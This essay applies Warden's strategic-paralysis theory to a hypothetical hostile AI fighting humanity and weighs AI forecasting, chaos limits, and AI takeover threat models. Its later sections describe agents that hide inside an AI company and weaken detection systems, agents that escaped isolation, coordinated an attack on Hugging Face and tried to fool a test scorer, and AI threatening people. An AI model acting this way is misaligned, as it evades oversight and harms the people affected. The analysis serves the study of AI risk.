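Researchers have recently tried to predict individuals with *large language models*, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park and colleagues used two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. They gave each interview to a language model and asked it to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, as that person would.

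The simulations were 85 percent as accurate at predicting participants' answers as the participants were at repeating them two weeks later. The score is relative to people's own consistency. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers, a simulation that scores 85 percent matches 68 percent of the original answers. Accuracy also varied widely by question. Simulations using GPT-4o matched 75 percent of answers about prayer in schools but only 33 percent about spending on space exploration.

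A simulation given only a person's demographic details, such as age and sex, reached about 70 percent on the same scale. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, treats the difference of about 15 points as what the interview added. It also describes the test as narrow, since the test compared recorded answers and did not follow people over time. Unlike the cooperative participants, an enemy leader would not sit for the interview, although speeches and past decisions might partly replace it.

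For groups, the advantage over simple methods is again modest. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests a system that simulates answers to opinion surveys. The system got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for a statistical model based on demographics. The paper also reports earlier findings that language models tend to distort the spread of opinions and exaggerate the effects of experiments. Exaggerated effects would be dangerous for a planner, who would expect each action to change more minds than it did.

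Centaur is a model built to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Its developers further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 kinds of task. It predicted behavior better than the specialized models psychologists had written for each task. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, accepted that Centaur predicts well but denied that it explains how people think. He called it a path toward a model of behavior without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises similar doubts about treating humanlike behavior as evidence of humanlike mental processes.

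A planner who only wants predictions could reasonably ignore this dispute as long as conditions stay the same, but an attack changes them. A model that has learned what people usually do, but not why, may fail when they are cold, frightened or angry in a way that nobody in the training data was. Volunteers in psychology experiments also play for small stakes and have little reason to fool the experimenter.

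### AI against human forecasters

Tournaments test more directly whether AI can predict events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks AI programs and ten professional forecasters the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. It hides the professionals' answers so that the programs can't copy them, then compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best programs. A score of zero means the two groups did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

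In the second quarter of 2025 the programs clearly lost to the professionals, scoring −20.03. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 over 99 questions, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported −0.26 for the summer. Neither 2026 score is far enough from zero to show that the professionals are still better. Individual professionals did somewhat better than the team score suggests. Nine of the ten beat every program in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

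AI has had similar results in other contests. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions for ForecastBench, its own test, in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done since.

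Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticized that comparison because the people in it had stopped forecasting two years earlier. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The Metaculus results are stronger evidence because the people and the programs answered the same questions at the same time.

Good Judgment also suspected that the programs were relying on prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see that price before they answer. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of the 527 forecasters on the test, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably improved on the price. A military planner would have no such price to use, because there is no public market on how an enemy would respond to a secret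 plan.

Some of the AI systems' advantages would carry over to war. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with an AI firm wrote that a program can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and that one had read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. Skilled people can also forecast further ahead. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Political events are therefore predictable enough for skill to improve forecasts.

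But an attacker needs answers to conditional questions, such as "If we impose an embargo, will the troops leave the island by June?" These are harder than the questions the tournaments test, such as "Will the troops leave the island by June?" Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found them significantly worse at these. Experts there thought the systems had probably improved since but still did worse than top superforecasters.

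Even a correct answer to the conditional question can mislead. If coalitions mostly impose embargoes on governments that are already weak, the troops would often leave after an embargo, but they might have left anyway. The planner needs to know what the embargo would *cause*. Nobody has yet shown how well AI systems answer such questions about the real world, where a forecaster can never see what would have happened otherwise. The institute is testing them on Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again.

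Astral Codex Ten also points out that the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things happened in the past, and that method seems to have failed where the past was a poor guide. They would have no past cases to start from in predicting the effects of a new kind of attack on a whole society.

### Superintelligence and omniscience

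All of this evidence comes from existing systems, and future ones may be far more capable. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, an essay for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson considered what would limit a *superintelligence* that could have any amount of thinking power but must still obey the laws of physics. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had described a mind that knew the position of everything and could calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson replied that such a mind would need perfect measurements. Quantum physics rules these out, and in a chaotic system an error the size of an atom soon becomes large enough to see, so some predictions are impossible for any intelligence.

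AI Impacts thought that chaos probably limits how well people can be predicted. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and if the whole brain does too, even a superintelligence could not predict some of what a person will do. That would make it harder to control people precisely over a long period. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to a familiar story in which an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a long series of events that the AI had planned. Chaos makes such a plan very unlikely to work.

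The claim about physics is solid, but the claim about people is less certain, as the essay admits, because nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny disturbances or smooths them out. Readers also pointed out that human manipulators do well without predicting anyone exactly. For example, a swindler needs to know that enough victims will pay, but not which words each one will use.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies to this kind of argument that if chaos made planning impossible, humans could not plan either, yet they build bridges and win wars. Chaos would protect people from a superintelligence only if humans had already found nearly all the regularities useful for planning. There is no good reason to assume that they have, given how quickly science still advances.

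The same reply points out that an agent can avoid chaotic situations or stabilize them. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You can't predict a game of pinball* similarly observed that skilled players avoid situations they can't control. An attacker could likewise look for *robust* actions, which work however the enemy responds. Blocking both roads stops the supplies without the attacker having to predict which road the defender will choose. Warden's parallel attack was partly robust in this sense, because an attacker who hits everything doesn't need to know which target matters most. But robust actions usually take more resources. Blocking both roads takes twice the force, so greater intelligence helps only if the attacker can use it to find a way to do the same thing with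 fewer resources.

An agent can also get around the prediction horizon by repeatedly correcting its course. If errors double every two days, and the agent measures the system and corrects its course that often, the error never grows to more than twice what it was after the last correction. The agent can stay on course for years without predicting more than two days ahead, much as a driver follows a winding road. This is the strongest reply to Heninger and Johnson because it accepts everything they proved about prediction.

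It depends on staying in contact, however. One commenter on the essay noted that if an agent loses its connection to a chaotic system, the system stops doing what the agent wanted. Another added that people closer to events can see what is happening sooner and undo the agent's work, even if they are much less intelligent, unless the agent can first disable them. They could also make some decisions at random, as in the game of matching pennies. An attacker in war often gets slow and misleading reports of the effects of its strikes, so it may not know how to adjust.

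The attacker can also limit the enemy's choices. A besieged garrison may surrender on Monday or on Friday, and the besieger doesn't mind which. US Joint Forces Command had hoped to limit its adversaries' choices in the same way. This requires knowing all the enemy's options, and in Millennium Challenge Van Riper found one that Blue had not closed off. A superintelligence would probably think of more of the enemy's options than a military staff could, but missing one may be as bad as missing ten if the enemy finds it.

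### What a 95 percent link would require

The embargo plan had five links and worked about a third of the time when each link held 80 percent of the time. Suppose that much better modeling raises each link to 95 percent, and that the links are still independent:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The plan now works about three times in four. Many commanders would accept those odds, so the argument against long chains is much weaker if the 95 percent figure is accurate.

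Better forecasting doesn't by itself make a link in a plan more likely to hold. If a president would give in six times out of ten, a perfect forecaster would say 60 percent. To raise the odds of success to 95 percent, an attacker would have to change the circumstances or search many possible plans for one whose links hold more often.

If a link had held in all of 59 comparable cases, a planner could be 95 percent confident that it holds at least 95 percent of the time, because a weaker link would have less than a 5 percent chance of holding in all 59 (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). With a single failure, the planner would need 93 cases for the same confidence. Engineers can collect that many observations of a pump or a power line, but nobody has 59 comparable cases of presidents under pressure from mine owners. For links of that kind, the estimate would have to come from a model, and the planner would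 need separate evidence that the model was right about people in similar danger.

Searching through many plans also makes the best one look better than it is. If 100 plans would each really work half the time, and a model's estimates are typically off by ten percentage points, the highest estimate will be around 75 percent by luck alone. Cantrell and colleagues guarded against this "winner's curse" by choosing their best model on one group of families and testing it on another. An attacker has no second copy of the enemy to test a plan on, and a simulated copy would share the faults of the model behind it.

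The improvement is also likely to be uneven. If modeling gives each of the two physical links of the embargo a 99 percent chance of working but leaves each of the three human links at 80 percent, the plan works about half the time. A second try at each human link would raise the plan's chance of success to 87 percent, but only if the attacker can tell when the first try has failed.

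## Could a hostile AI model human civilization as five rings?

Warden did not limit his theory to aircraft. His 1995 article listed computer viruses alongside explosives as weapons an attacker might use, so nothing in the theory rules out an attacker that is itself a machine. It is less clear that the theory covers the defender, because the hostile AI that worries writers on AI risk would be fighting all of humanity, which is not an organization. Those writers do not argue in Warden's terms, and the comparisons with his rings in this section are not theirs.

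### Humanity has no command

Humanity has no outside suppliers, so it sustains itself better than any state does. But it fails Warden's test for a strategic entity because it does not direct itself. The United Nations cannot order the armies of its 193 member states to fight or to stop.

Three of the five rings are easy to fill in. Humanity's system essentials include energy, food and money, its infrastructure includes transport and industry, and its population is about eight billion. Its armed forces fit the model less well, because they mostly protect some people from others. Humanity also has no single leadership, so that ring is either empty or contains 193 governments.

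Because the center ring is empty, an attacker has no world leader to capture, but nobody can organize a common defense either. Governments that distrust one another already partly fit Warden's description of a paralyzed enemy, so an attacker might only have to keep them from uniting. But hostile governments can unite quickly. Britain and the Soviet Union had been hostile for two decades, yet they signed an agreement to fight together within three weeks of Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941.

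Clausewitz applied the center of gravity only to an enemy with enough unity, so he might have advised against applying it to human civilization. A planner who still wants to use the five rings can either give each state its own set or treat the systems that states share as the outer rings of a single enemy.

### A separate set of rings for each state

Most states are small, so suppose the average state has 100 vital targets instead of Warden's few hundred. The world would then have 19,300 vital targets, about 127 times as many as the coalition planned to strike in the first 24 hours of the Gulf War.

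The attacker would also need to be extremely reliable. Suppose it could paralyze any one state 99 percent of the time, and that success in one state did not affect the others. The chance of paralyzing all of them would be:

0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 0.14

On average, about two states would escape. To have a 90 percent chance of paralyzing every state, the attacker would need about a 99.95 percent chance of success against each one. If it instead concentrated on the 20 most powerful states, it would have an 82 percent chance of paralyzing them all, but more than 170 others would then have warning and time to respond. In reality, the outcomes would not be independent. States that use the same equipment might be paralyzed together, and a method that failed against one government might fail against many similar ones.

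The attacker would also need to understand 193 governments and economies. This would overwhelm a military staff, but perhaps not an AI that can run many copies of itself. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimated how many copies there might be. He assumed that the first AI able to do a remote worker's job would arrive around 2036, take 10³⁰ computing operations to train and need 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computing power used for training could then run the system for:

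10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

Whoever trained it could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to 6 percent of the world's working-age population, or more than 1.5 million copies per country. Both inputs are rough estimates. If running a copy took ten times as much computing power, there would be only 30 million copies, which is still far more than the number of analysts any government employs.

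More analysts would not remove the limits on prediction that come from missing data, chaos and opponents who react, nor would they give an AI the means to attack. Warden noted that Iraq could not reach any of America's inner rings in 1991, and that a state in this position could attack them only indirectly, through psychological or unconventional warfare. An AI without a body would start out closer to Iraq's position than to America's. Karnofsky thought it could overcome this by earning money, recruiting human allies and using machines that people had already put under its control.

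### Shared systems as common outer rings

The other way to keep the model is to treat humanity as one system with many small centers and shared outer rings, which would include world trade, finance, communications and widely used software. This fits Clausewitz's condition better, because the connections are real.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective software update, which Microsoft estimated crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals in several countries postponed treatment. Technicians had most of the computers working again within days, often after repairing them one at a time by hand. The accident supports the idea that shared software can make distant organizations fail together. It also shows how quickly people can recover when most other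 systems still work and nobody is trying to stop the repairs.

On this version of the model, an attacker would have fewer things to disable, and some of the effects would be simultaneous without extra effort. It would need to know more about engineering and less about each country's politics. But the damage would still have to achieve one of Warden's two results. Pressure on 193 governments would produce many different decisions. Making resistance impossible everywhere would take much deeper damage, because societies ration and substitute, and depend on the shared systems to very different degrees. The International Telecommunication Union estimated in 2025 that 2.2 billion people did not use the internet. Many of them would suffer if world trade stopped, but their villages could still organize themselves.

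| | One state, as in Warden's theory | Every state separately | Shared global systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | A few hundred vital elements | Tens of thousands | Unknown, but probably far fewer |
| Simultaneity | Within days | Everywhere, before governments can warn one another | Partly automatic where systems have little slack |
| Knowledge | One government and one economy | 193 of each | Physical links worldwide, and how each society copes without them |
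| Main difficulty for the attacker | Repairs | States that escape | Damage to systems the attacker also uses |

Treating shared systems as outer rings also abandons Warden's ranking. If there is no single center, a planner cannot judge a system's importance by its distance from the center. The planner can still study connections, as Rinaldi had recommended, but doing so does not require five rings.

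### Surrender, survivors and a shared power supply

Nobody could surrender on behalf of humanity, so the war would be harder to end than any war between states. An attacker could demand surrender from each of the 193 UN member states, but a government that gave in could not make its neighbors stop fighting, and might not be able to stop its own citizens.

Whether that would protect anyone depends on what the attacker wants. An AI that wanted people to build something for it would need their obedience, but one that only wanted them not to interfere would not need a surrender. Coercion could also work on some people but not others. Karnofsky suggests in his Cold Takes essay that AI systems might threaten individuals, or promise to treat their allies better once they were in charge. Warden's model does little to account for members of the enemy who change sides.

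Survivors of an attack would be a further problem for the attacker. If it meant to kill everyone, they could not save themselves by surrendering, so each might fight on independently, as in the general uprising that Warden treated as an exception.

In 2025, a RAND team led by Michael Vermeer studied a related question, whether AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's initial hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they expected people to be too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. After examining nuclear war, disease and climate change, they concluded that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to cause extinction. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive,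 and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species.

These numbers are of little use for judging paralysis, because the team deliberately considered only human extinction, not the collapse of society. A civilization could lose the ability to resist long before its last members died. Recovery would also be slow, since 800,000 survivors increasing by 1 percent a year would need more than 900 years to reach eight billion again.

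Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes a similar objection. It argues that an AI that had taken lasting control would not have to hurry, since it could finish its plans at any later time. This is a good reply if the control really is lasting. Scattered survivors would matter most before then, while they could still damage the attacker's machines and persuade the workers it needed to stop working.

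The most important difference from 1991 is the attacker's own needs. American aircraft bombed Iraqi power stations without cutting off electricity in Washington, but a hostile AI would get its electricity and computer chips from the same systems as everyone else. Its five rings would therefore overlap with humanity's. Its organic essentials would be power and computing, its infrastructure would be data centers and networks, and its population, at first, would be the human technicians who kept them running.

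Suppose a country produces 100 units of electricity, of which people's essential uses take 55 and the AI's data centers take 5. If the AI attacked the grid and cut output by 40 units, the remaining 60 would be just enough for both. But the government would decide who received the power, and officials who suspected that the AI had caused the blackout would cut off its data centers first. The AI would then lose all of its electricity, while people would lose only comforts and some of their industry.

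An AI could avoid this only by securing its own supply or by taking control of how people shared out the rest. Vermeer's team likewise listed four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the ability to carry on without human support, the aim itself, control of the physical systems involved, and the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. The team thought the attempt would fail if any of the four was missing.

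People have some protection for now because AI depends on them, but that protection would weaken as robots took over more of the maintenance of power stations and data centers. This shift would also make people more dependent on AI.

### Could dependence on AI create a center?

Humanity has no center now, but it may develop one. A few companies make nearly all of the most advanced computer chips, many organizations run the same software, and people are letting AI systems make more of their decisions. If this continues, governments could come to rely on the same AI system for advice, even though they have no common commander.

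*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why people might hand over so much. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests largely because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI could do this work better, a company that kept close human oversight would lose business to one that did not, and the leaders of a state that kept it would fear falling behind their rivals. People would gradually lose influence without any AI planning it.

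A calculation, which is not theirs, shows how such delegation could create a center. Suppose each of 193 governments relies on its own officials and has a 1 percent chance of being unable to act on any given day. On average, about two governments are out of action each day, and the chance that all of them are is practically zero. Now suppose they all rely on one AI system, which also has a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day. The average is still about two, but now all 193 governments are out of action together on about one day in 100 and all can act on the other days.

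This happens only if the governments cannot manage without the system. An AI that only gives advice is not a center in this sense, because officials can ignore it or ask someone else. However, this could change through a process that Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train for it, and after some years few people may be left who could do the work if the AI failed.

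A hostile AI in that position would already occupy the center, so it would have no reason to attack it. Warden's theory would then apply to the people trying to remove the AI, who would be planning a decapitation and would have to paralyze their own institutions to carry it out.

Suppose an AI takeover would cause people 1,000 units of harm and switching the AI off would prevent it. If switching it off causes 10 units of harm, people should do so once they think a takeover is at least 1 percent likely. If they depend on the AI so heavily that switching it off causes 500 units of harm, they should wait until the probability reaches 50 percent. They would then need much stronger evidence to act, and the AI might have more control over the evidence they saw.

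Ajeya Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* describes one such path. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) would first establish a hidden presence inside an AI company. As the company handed them more of its work, they would bring in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. By then, governments and militaries might depend fully on AI, which would allow the agents to seize power by force. In August 2026, Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. She called the later steps plausible but gave no probability for them.

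Cotra was writing about an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages and divide up work. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows that agents can organize themselves on a large scale without instructions. But these agents' main aim was to fool the automated scorer of a test, and their cooperation sometimes broke down into conflicts. The incident is not evidence that they could model or disable a society.

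The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect dependence to grow much more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and predict that organizations will take decades to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, people will have time to notice when they rely too heavily on one system and to keep alternatives. But even if most organizations move slowly, one reckless government or company could hand over important decisions to AI years before the others, and its rivals might then feel forced to follow.

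Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against restricting AI to a handful of approved providers, because many organizations would then share the same weaknesses. People who fear a takeover have a similar worry but draw different conclusions about policy.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* describe a society that slides toward disaster without resisting. These accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that could slow it, such as protest, political movements and people's dislike of being managed by machines. Countries also adopt technology at different speeds, and the United States and China are developing AI in separate, competing industries. If this continues, the world might end up with two or more centers instead of one.

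Jedlička's objection is partly fair. People have often resisted new technology and sometimes changed its course, so there is good reason to expect a struggle, but Jedlička doesn't give good reasons to expect that people would win it. Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, and argued that competition would displace those who refused to use AI and that a state with automated police could prevent effective protest. They also thought that using one institution to restrain another might only move the problem. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and supported everyone who had lost a job, people would depend on the government, but the government would no longer depend on their taxes.

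A struggle would also make humanity harder to model. Jedlička notes that a false rumor that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect a very powerful AI may strike, panic, pass laws or start conflicts before it exists. Jedlička calls a sharp break of this kind a "social singularity". An AI that had learned how societies behaved in calmer years could have an outdated model by the time it acted.

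### Which arguments about AI rely on paralysis?

Some of the main works in this debate describe very different ways people could lose control, and others give reasons to doubt that they will. The last column compares each work with Warden's theory, a comparison the works themselves do not make.

| Work | What it argues | Nearest idea in Warden's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay | A large population of cooperating AIs could defeat humanity by force | Paralysis is one option among several |
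| Yudkowsky and Soares | A superintelligence would kill everyone, by means nobody can specify beforehand | None is necessary |
| RAND's study, as told in Scientific American | AI would find it very hard to kill everyone, though it might be possible | The study concerns annihilation, which Warden thought rare and seldom useful |
| Kulveit and colleagues | People lose influence as institutions stop needing them | The result resembles paralysis, but nobody attacks |
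| Narayanan and Kapoor | People can keep control as AI spreads slowly | Resilience, which makes paralysis harder |

Karnofsky comes closest to Warden. By defeat he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He suggests that AI systems might build overwhelming military strength, develop extremely powerful weapons, or get into computer systems so thoroughly that they could disable or control most other people's equipment. The last of these closely resembles strategic paralysis. However, his main argument is about numbers. He thinks humanity would be in serious trouble if it faced a rival population of similar size and skill whose members worked together, even if each was no more intelligent than a person. That is closer to the older idea that the side with more people and resources usually wins.

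He also rejects the hope that many competing companies and governments would keep one another's AI systems in check. He argues that if the systems had more in common with each other than with their owners, only the total strength of each side would matter. This conclusion depends on AI systems from rival companies cooperating, which he assumes for the sake of argument.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would have goals its makers had not chosen, and would kill everyone while pursuing them. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* reproduces a survey response from a researcher who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* and who regards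 both a quick catastrophe of this kind and a gradual one as possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not need a model like the five rings, because they claim to know who would win, not how. They compare the conflict to a chess game between a beginner and a very strong program. The beginner cannot predict the program's moves but can safely predict that it will win.

The comparison with chess explains why an attack may exist even if a defender can't imagine it. But chess players start with the same pieces, while an AI that relied on its opponents' power stations and technicians would start at a disadvantage. It might still win, since specialized chess programs can beat grandmasters in fast games after giving up a knight. Nobody knows how large an AI's disadvantage would be in a conflict with humanity, or how much intelligence it would need to overcome it.
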